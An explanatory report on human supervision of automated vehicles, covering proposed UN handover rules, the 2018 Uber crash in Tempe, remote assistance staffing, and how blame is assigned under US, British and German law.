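Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of changes to the UN working group for its October 2026 meeting. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the changes.

| Proposed change | Gap in the adopted text |
|---|---|
| The user must be in a position to operate the controls and must have responded appropriately to the handover, and may look at several relevant areas | A hand on the wheel and a look in one direction may be enough |
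| The ADS reduces its control gradually as the user takes over, and may increase it again if the car starts to behave unsafely | No set method for transferring control |
| The ADS makes a safe stop if the user is not suitably engaged when the time runs out | No explicit end to a handover that has failed |
| A Level 3 ADS makes a safe stop if there is too little time for a handover | An unprepared person may receive control |
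| An early notice to prepare does not count as the start of the handover | No clear starting point for the procedure |
| Warnings continue until the handover ends, and get stronger if the user does not re-engage | No detailed rules on warnings |
| The car's own entertainment stops when the handover begins | A film could keep playing |

The older Regulation No. 157 already spells out rules on stronger warnings, stopping if nobody responds, and switching off entertainment on the car's screens. Several of the proposals would add these protections to the newer regulation, and it is hard to see why a car with a wider operational design domain should have fewer of them.

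The change to "suitably engaged" is the most valuable because it requires evidence that the person can drive, not just that they are touching the wheel. Its weak point is the word "appropriate". A small steering correction on a straight road would show that the driver can steer, but not that they have noticed a lorry in the next lane.

A gradual handover makes sense given the evidence that drivers' steering stays unsteady for many seconds after they take over. It would also let the ADS take back full control if the driver swerves dangerously. But the driver and the ADS would both be steering for a short time, and the driver may not be able to feel how much of the steering is theirs. If the car crashed during the handover, it could also be harder to establish who was driving. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the driver until the end of a defined "transition period" to take control,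 and when that period ends matters for the driver's legal protection.

The proposals do not solve the problem of handheld devices. The rule on entertainment would apply only to activities that the vehicle provides or enables, as in Regulation No. 157, so it would stop a film on the dashboard but not one on a phone. The car could detect the phone with a cabin camera and ask the driver to take over earlier, but the proposals, as summarised, do not require this.

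None of these changes is binding yet. The new UN working group that will consider amendments holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. It decides by consensus, so a few opponents could delay or weaken the proposals.

### When no request comes

All of these protections depend on the ADS recognising that it needs help. Regulation No. 157 requires the system to recognise "all situations" in which it must hand back control, but a system cannot report a hazard it has missed, such as the motorway construction zones that Waymo's cars sometimes failed to recognise.

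Suppose that in every million miles, a system meets 100 situations it cannot handle. It detects 99 of them, and in 1 per cent of those the takeover and the safe stop both fail. It misses the other one, and the car crashes.

| | Crashes after a request | Crashes without a request | Total per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 |
| Handovers fail a tenth as often | 0.10 | 1 | 1.10 |
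| The system misses a tenth as many situations | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Better handovers alone could not bring this car below 1 crash per million miles. To get below that rate, the developer would have to make the system better at detecting when it has reached its limits, or restrict where it drives to avoid the situations it misses.

Regulation No. 157 requires continuous self-checks, including confirmation that the sensors have detected an object at least as far away as their declared range. These checks can reveal a dirty or failing sensor, but not whether the software has classified a real obstacle as harmless.

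The person in the seat offers limited protection. Someone who was reading would probably notice a burst tyre because the car would shake, but would get no such signal from a misread lane marking until the car moved the wrong way.

Crash records could help show how common these silent failures are. In comments to NHTSA on the draft global regulation, Consumer Reports (2026) asked for crash reports to state whether the ADS had issued a takeover request or begun a safe stop, and whether it was operating outside its domain. It also wanted companies to report the miles driven with the ADS on. Without knowing whether the ADS issued a request, a regulator looking at a Level 3 crash cannot tell a driver who ignored a request from one who never received it.

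## Do safety operators and remote staff do better?

Unlike private motorists, safety operators are paid to watch the road, and their employer can select, train, film and dismiss them. If training and employment could solve the vigilance problem, safety operators should be much better than motorists at catching a vehicle's mistakes. The best-documented case is the crash on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The account below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

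### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own ADS. At 9.58 pm it was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road. Herzberg was walking across the road, well away from any marked crossing. The ADS detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | How the ADS classified her | Where it expected her to go |
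|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

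Uber's automated driving system reported no sensor faults. But it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was walking across the road. Uber also had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Years later, Autoware failed a test of the same competence in simulation.

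The ADS planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible, and only emergency braking could have helped. Uber had programmed the ADS to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because it was worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the ADS gave her no alert. After the delay, the ADS would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the ADS planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

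The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system working. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a track with a dummy. Uber relied on the operator to make up for the loss of a safeguard that an ordinary customer's XC90 had.

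### What the operator was doing

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, one glance on the same stretch of road lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

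The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure assumes that the driver first saw her as the car came out of a bend, which left 1.9 seconds to begin full braking. An operator with a reaction time of 1.3 seconds could do that, but only by spending no more than 0.6 seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself.

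Uber had given her a three-week training course, which normally included track exercises with dummy pedestrians crossing without warning. She had driven the route 73 times with the ADS on, had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

Her employer, Uber, banned phone use and had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated fatigue policy.

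Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

### The board's findings

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not Uber.

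The board listed the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian among its findings but not in its statement of probable cause. It reasoned that a system still in development can be expected to fail, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. Under this reasoning, the operator must monitor the system, but the company is also responsible for whether a person can realistically do so.

The board asked NHTSA to make safety self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing an ADS on public roads, and to check how developers monitor their operators. NHTSA's guidance is still voluntary as of December 2026. The board also asked Arizona to require testers to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the association of state vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and told Uber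 to finish setting up a safety management system.

### Do training and employment solve the problem?

One crash cannot show how often trained operators miss an error. The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", although her choice to watch a show could also be simple misconduct. Uber found 18 violations without searching systematically, which suggests that she was not the only one.

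Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning. It listed 37 crashes and incidents with the ADS on between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. In one of the others, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. A company that looked only at these records might have concluded that other drivers were mostly at fault.

In Avride's account of its crashes in Dallas, the car could veer too suddenly for the operator to react. Training and discipline can reduce phone use, but they can't give an attentive operator more time to react.

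### Good practice for safety operators

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with much stricter rules.

| Measure | Before the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | One operator | Two operators |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Attention monitoring | Recordings that supervisors rarely watched | A chime after several seconds looking away, and a report to a supervisor |
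| Training | At least 3 weeks | At least 3 weeks, with added work on distraction and communication between the crew |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph, on a one-mile loop |

The crash gives the clearest support to attention monitoring. A camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds would have reacted to the 26.5-second glance, more than 20 minutes before Herzberg stepped into the road. It would do less for an operator who was looking ahead without taking anything in, like the drivers in the track experiment who hit an obstacle they were looking at.

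The case for a second person rests mainly on reasoning. The NTSB thought that a second operator could spot hazards and would remind the first to do the job. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a television show playing. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. But the NTSB did not compare crash rates for one- and two-person crews, and a colleague who is typing notes may miss the same hazard.

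Shift limits protect against fatigue, which the NTSB ruled out as a factor in the Tempe crash. The car had been on public roads for only 39 minutes. According to Bainbridge, people struggle to keep watching for rare events after half an hour, but the new limit is two hours. Rotating the two operators more often would fit that research better.

Operator selection has the weakest support. Uber already screened applicants for age, driving experience and traffic violations, and the NTSB found that the operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the system played no part in the crash. A clean driving record shows that someone drives well, not that they can monitor an automated vehicle for hours.

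The lower speed may have been the most useful change, because it made the car less dependent on its operators. Braking distance from 25 mph is less than a third of that from 45 mph. Uber also fixed several software faults and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Staff on board in Austin and London

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. This person could order the car to stop but had no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla later put the employee in the driver's seat for motorway trips, and in January 2026 it began carrying some passengers with no employee in the car.

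Someone in the passenger seat can help if a car is about to roll into a junction, but can do little about an oncoming vehicle that drifts over the centre line, because stopping would not avoid it. Tesla's March 2026 letter to Senator Markey described the Austin service as having been "fully autonomous" since June 2025, without mentioning the employees on board.

*UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 4 September 2026 that Wayve and Uber had launched a supervised taxi service in London. Passengers there can ride in an automated car, but a person, rather than the ADS, still does the monitoring.

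Operating without a safety driver requires several further approvals. The British government published guidance for driverless pilots on 31 March. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), a company needs vehicle approval and registration, a special order for the vehicle and a legal listing. A passenger service also needs a government permit, which requires Transport for London's consent.

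In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is sceptical about giving that consent soon. The committee heard of hesitant driving, unexpected manoeuvres and poor interactions with emergency services, and was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. It also pointed out that the cars on trial are not wheelchair accessible, and that without a driver nobody would be there to help an older or disabled passenger get in.

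### Four kinds of remote work

A company that takes the operator out of the car usually keeps remote staff, and the terms for what they do are confusing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the new UN rules mention remote functions 19 times but define only one, remote termination. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a UK proposal from October 2026 to sort the terms into four categories.

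| Category | What the remote person does | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the ADS until somebody lifts the order | Nobody, once the vehicle has stopped |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The ADS |
| Remote assistance | Gives the ADS information | The ADS |
| Remote driving | Controls the vehicle | The remote person |

Most American companies say their staff only assist. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that the ADS follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. May Mobility and Zoox gave similar accounts.

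Tesla goes further by letting its staff, as a last resort, take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph towards the hard shoulder. Waymo says it has used this tool only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

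### Why advice cannot replace a driver

A remote assistant normally helps only when the ADS requests it. In Tempe, the ADS did not detect that it needed help until 1.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had sent a request then, the crash would have happened before anyone could read it and reply. Waymo acknowledges that its requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance".

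Delay has two parts. The first is the signal's travel time. Waymo gives a median one-way time of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The second, much longer part is the time a person takes to understand the scene and answer. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. At 45 mph, a car travels 5 metres in 250 milliseconds and 60 metres in three seconds.

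*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises the differences in signal delay between companies. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to staff, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. The paper cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. In remote driving, a late steering command can cause a crash, whereas a car waiting for advice should still be avoiding obstacles. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the low speed is an important safeguard.

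A connection can also fail completely. Waymo, Aurora, Nuro and Zoox say their vehicles can reach a safe stop without help. Markey's office replies that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place to stop by itself, which may be hard if it asked for help because it did not understand the road ahead.

Finally, remote staff share their attention among many vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. This works only if few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at traffic lights that had gone dark. The company said the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

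The companies' main reassurance is that the ADS can reject bad advice. That is plausible when an agent suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it, but less convincing when the car sends the agent a factual question that it could not answer confidently itself, as the Waymo car behind the school bus in Austin did. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this mistake.

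### What companies disclosed in 2026

Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026, and all of them refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests would mean little because the ADS resolves most of them before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests changed the vehicle's driving plan.

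Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on how much attention remote agents could give each trip. Seventy agents working around the clock without pause would provide about 42 million seconds of work a week, or about 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly trips that Waymo reported. They therefore could not have been watching every journey as a safety operator would. The average does not show whether help is spread thinly over all trips or concentrated on a few difficult ones. It is also out of date, because Waymo has since expanded from 6 cities to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

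The replies also describe working conditions. Tesla's remote staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift, while Aurora's shifts last 12 hours, including breaks. Waymo retests its agents every six months, and in 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme against an industry guide. Waymo measures both how quickly agents handle a request and whether they are right. Answering a queue of questions is less monotonous than watching an empty road, but pressure to be quick could encourage careless answers.

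On 31 March, Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office also announced plans for a bill on where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is allowed and what companies must report.

### Staffing as a sign of confidence

Each arrangement suggests what a company trusts its vehicle to do alone.

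| Arrangement | What the company trusts the vehicle to do |
|---|---|
| Operator in the driver's seat | Drive most of the time, with someone ready to correct it |
| Employee in the passenger seat | Avoid any danger that an order to stop would not solve |
| Nobody on board, with remote driving at low speed | Avoid crashes, though it may get stuck |
| Nobody on board, with remote assistance only | Avoid crashes and get itself moving again once it has advice |

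These are only rough signs, because a company may keep an operator to comply with the law, as California requires for the first stage of testing, or remove people to save money. Uber halved its crews to run more cars, and five months later its software still could not recognise a woman walking across a road.

A better measure of confidence would be how well a vehicle copes when its requests for help go unanswered. The UK's October paper suggests that the UN might eventually set requirements for this. On a closed track, a regulator could ignore a vehicle's requests at a blocked lane or a broken traffic light and record whether it waits safely, finds another way or stops where it endangers others.

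## Who is held responsible when the human fails to correct the vehicle?

After a crash, prosecutors can charge somebody with a crime, injured people can sue for damages, and a regulator can fine a company or withdraw its permission to operate. Each of these consequences can fall on whoever had the job of watching the vehicle, or on whoever could have prevented the harm. In Tempe, Uber had told its operator to watch the road, but Uber could have kept Volvo's emergency braking on, alerted her sooner or left a second person in the car.

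### The prosecution in Tempe

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so Yavapai County decided whether to charge the company. In a short letter, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

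Maricopa County then charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. A conviction could have meant eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, which means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

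LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, which made a crash only a matter of time. The defence also disputed what she had been looking at, saying that the television show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone. If that was true, her job had contributed to the distraction. No jury decided whether it was true, because she pleaded guilty.

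A camera had recorded the operator looking down, so her conduct was fairly easy to prove. At Uber, different people had made many decisions, some for plausible reasons, such as delaying the brakes to avoid false alarms. That may be why prosecutors found the company harder to charge, although Polk's letter doesn't confirm it.

Prosecutors have taken a similar approach to private motorists. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter in 2022, in what LAist reported was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partially automated system. He later received probation.

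In both cases, the person told to watch was the one prosecuted. Vasquez could also have prevented the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg if she had watched the road. But the company could have prevented the crash too, which makes prosecuting only Vasquez harder to defend.

Uber did face other consequences. Fortune reported that it settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor barred it from further testing in the state.

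### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American civil case concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

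McGee settled separately, so the trial was about Tesla. Angulo and Benavides' family argued that the car's design was defective in three ways:

- McGee could use Autopilot on a road where it should not have been available.
- The car checked for hands on the wheel, but had no camera to check whether he was watching the road.
- Automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane.

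They also argued that Tesla had not given adequate warnings.

Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the collision at that speed, and that McGee had not read its warnings.

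In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought the company's total to $243 million.

Florida's law on defective products covers more than correct use, so a court can hold Tesla liable for a crash that was mostly the driver's fault. One test is whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended "or in a reasonably ...". The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If a manufacturer can foresee that drivers will stop watching, it has to design for their inattention.

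The plaintiffs also used Tesla's publicity to show why a driver might stop watching. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video in which viewers read that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla argued that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's statements, which it said were about future vehicles.

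### What remains open on appeal

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she said the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

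Supporters of Tesla filed briefs in July. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that drivers already knew they had to supervise such systems, and that the missing features had drawbacks. For example, a car that braked for objects outside its lane might brake for no reason and be hit from behind. The Chamber also warns that manufacturers will drop useful safety features if offering one leads juries to demand several more. This is a fair objection to the claim about braking, but it is weaker against a camera that watches the driver, because making the driver more attentive doesn't make any other part of the car less safe.

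The punitive damages are more vulnerable. Tesla argues that Florida requires reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. It says a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages on nearly identical evidence in *Tesla v. Banner* in 2025. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) makes a weaker argument, that punitive damages have no legal basis when the driver was primarily responsible. It is weaker because punitive damages punish the defendant's own conduct, and a company could behave very badly and still be only one-third responsible for a crash.

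The arguments made so far would lead to very different totals.

| If the appeal court decides that | Tesla would pay about |
|---|---|
| The whole verdict stands | $243 million |
| Punitive damages may be at most three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $170 million |
| Punitive damages may at most equal that share | $85 million |
| No punitive damages are due | $43 million |
| Tesla was not liable | Nothing |

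The court could also order a new trial. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the three-times limit. A Florida bill to limit the liability of manufacturers of such systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can refile it.

Such cases rarely reach a verdict. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in February 2023 in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph on a Californian motorway, killing the driver, Genesis Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injuring his brother. A judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Tesla then settled on confidential terms. The family may have received a large sum, but no court decided how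 to divide the blame.

### Fines, permits and traffic tickets

American regulators mostly deal with companies, because companies hold the permits and can change the vehicles. When NHTSA found Autopilot's driver monitoring too weak, Tesla had to recall the cars, even though the drivers were the ones not watching. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" deceptive and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided the suspension.

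Withdrawing a permit can be a severe penalty, as it was for Cruise in 2023, but fines are often small. Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. Both fines were for failing to report to investigators that its car had dragged a pedestrian, not for how the car drove.

Police officers issue traffic tickets to drivers, so ordinary traffic law did not fit driverless cars. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The state's regulator can look for patterns in these notices, but the notice itself carries no fine.

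### Britain gives the user immunity

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to try to settle these questions before the cars arrive. The Act requires every authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. This company must show that it is of good repute and has enough money to meet its obligations. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

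While the ADS drives, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". The user-in-charge does not commit a driving offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or drives dangerously. They must still be fit to take over, so they cannot be drunk, and they remain responsible for things such as insurance, the car's condition, children's seat belts and parking.

When the car issues a takeover request, the user's immunity continues until they take control or the transition period, say ten seconds, ends.

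| Seconds after the request | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The user is still reading and the car cuts in front of a lorry | The authorised entity |
| 7 | The user has taken the wheel and swerves into the next lane | The user |
| 12 | The user is still reading and the car drifts out of its lane | The user, who can be prosecuted as the driver |

If the user doesn't respond to a request to take over, the entity may also have to answer to the regulator, because an authorised car is supposed to handle that situation safely. If the car misses a hazard and so never issues a request, the transition period never starts. The user then stays immune and isn't punished for failing to notice the error.

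The entity faces regulatory sanctions, including fines, orders to fix the problem and the loss of its authorisation. It also commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result. But the company cannot be charged with dangerous driving. If an honest company's car kills someone by driving badly, there may be no criminal trial unless the company's failings are serious enough for corporate manslaughter.

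In civil claims, an Act of 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to investigate the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

None of this helps the driver of a car like McGee's. A driver assistance system does not pass the self-driving test, so its driver keeps all the ordinary criminal liability.

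### Germany keeps the driver

Germany took a different approach when it changed its Road Traffic Act for Level 3 in 2017. A person who switches on the ADS is still legally the driver. They may turn their attention away from the traffic, but must remain alert enough to take over without delay, either when the car prompts them or when they recognise (or obvious circumstances should have made them recognise) that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

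The second duty goes further than the British one. If the car shakes after a tyre bursts, a German driver who keeps reading may be at fault even if the car has issued no request. That seems reasonable for a burst tyre, but courts will have to decide what is obvious to a driver who was allowed to look away. Heavy rain may be obvious to someone reading a book, but missing lane markings probably are not.

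Compensation depends much less on the driver's behaviour. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was careless, and compulsory insurance covers this. The 2017 law doubled the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries caused by automated driving to €10 million per accident. German law also presumes that the driver was at fault unless they show that they behaved properly.

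For driverless vehicles, a 2021 law created the "technical supervisor", who oversees the vehicle from a distance but does not have to watch the road continuously. The supervisor must assess and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue, switch off the ADS when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself for safety. The supervisor is not legally the driver, so the presumption of fault doesn't apply to them, and the keeper's insurance must cover them.

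| | British user-in-charge | German Level 3 driver | German technical supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for how the ADS drives? | No | Only if they broke their own duties | Only if they broke their own duties |
| When must they act? | After a takeover request | After a request, or when the need is obvious | When the vehicle signals |
| Who pays the victim first? | The insurer | The keeper's insurer | The keeper's insurer |

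The technical supervisor's duties are easier to perform than those of Uber's operator because each begins with a signal, so the law doesn't require the supervisor to notice a rare error in hours of good driving. A supervisor may still approve a bad manoeuvre, as Waymo's remote agent effectively did with the school bus in Austin, and could then be liable for carelessness.

Both countries still need rules for recovering the money from a manufacturer whose software was at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

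### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of blaming the watcher in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human in an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The argument can be set out in four steps:

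1. In an automated system, many people and machines share control, including designers, managers, software and the operator.
2. As automation takes over more of the work, the operator has less control over what happens, but remains formally in charge.
3. After an accident, investigators and the public look for a person who was in control, and the operator is the nearest and most visible one.
4. The operator therefore receives more blame than their actual control justifies, and the others receive less.

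One of the older accidents Elish drew on was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. All 228 people on board died. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish pointed out that automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

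The first three steps fit Tempe well. Uber decided what the software would do, whether it would sound an alert and how many people sat in the car, while Vasquez was the one being filmed. The fourth step fits the criminal case, in which only Vasquez was punished, but not the NTSB's report, which criticised Uber at length, or the governor's ban on Uber's testing.

Vasquez could probably have prevented the collision by looking up a few seconds earlier, so it is also an exaggeration to say that she had little control. But her control covered only one journey, whereas Uber controlled how likely operators in all its cars were to be looking away when a pedestrian appeared. Uber already knew that some operators were breaking its phone rule. A fair division of blame would take both kinds of control into account.

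Benavides fits the argument even less well. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, so he had more control than the pilots or Vasquez. The jury gave him most of the blame but ordered Tesla to pay far more than its share of the compensation, so blaming the driver did little to protect the company. If the argument holds for supervised cars, the evidence is more likely to be in cases that never reach a jury, where a confidential settlement can leave the police report on the driver as the only public account of who was at fault.

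### The case for keeping the duty

A serious reply to Elish is that supervising drivers and paid safety operators accept a simple duty. If the law excused them for ignoring it on the grounds that a company could have done more, they would have less reason to put down their phones. Tesla argues similarly that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that those drivers should face the legal consequences.

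The reply is right about deliberate neglect, because the threat of punishment can influence a driver's choice to start a television show or reach for a phone. The threat is much less likely to prevent crashes like those in the test-track experiment, where drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it. Fear of prosecution would not have helped them realize that the car was about to fail. Criminal law could punish drivers who choose to look away and be more lenient with those who were watching but understood too late.

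The maker can be held responsible even if the driver still has a duty to watch the car. Drivers can reduce the share of dangerous errors that go uncorrected by paying attention. The maker can also reduce that share by installing better monitoring, and only the maker can make the errors rarer in the first place. A rule that punished only the driver would give the maker too little reason to do either. The Benavides jury avoided this problem by finding both responsible.

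Even a clear duty is fair only if the person understands it. Uber had trained Vasquez, but a private buyer may have seen only an advertisement. A company that has encouraged drivers to trust a car is in a weak position to blame them for relying on it too much.

### A duty of care for the computer driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), law professor William Widen and safety engineer Philip Koopman propose that the law recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. When an ADS is driving, a court would ask whether a person who drove the same way would have been negligent. If so, the manufacturer would pay, since a computer has no money and cannot learn from a judgment.

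Widen and Koopman's proposal would simplify many claims. In Benavides, the plaintiffs needed experts to explain which design features were missing, and Tesla attacked those experts for failing to name any 2019 car that had all of them. Under the proposal, someone hit by a driverless car that ran a red light wouldn't have to find the fault in its software, just as someone hit by a human driver who ran a red light doesn't have to explain why the driver did it.

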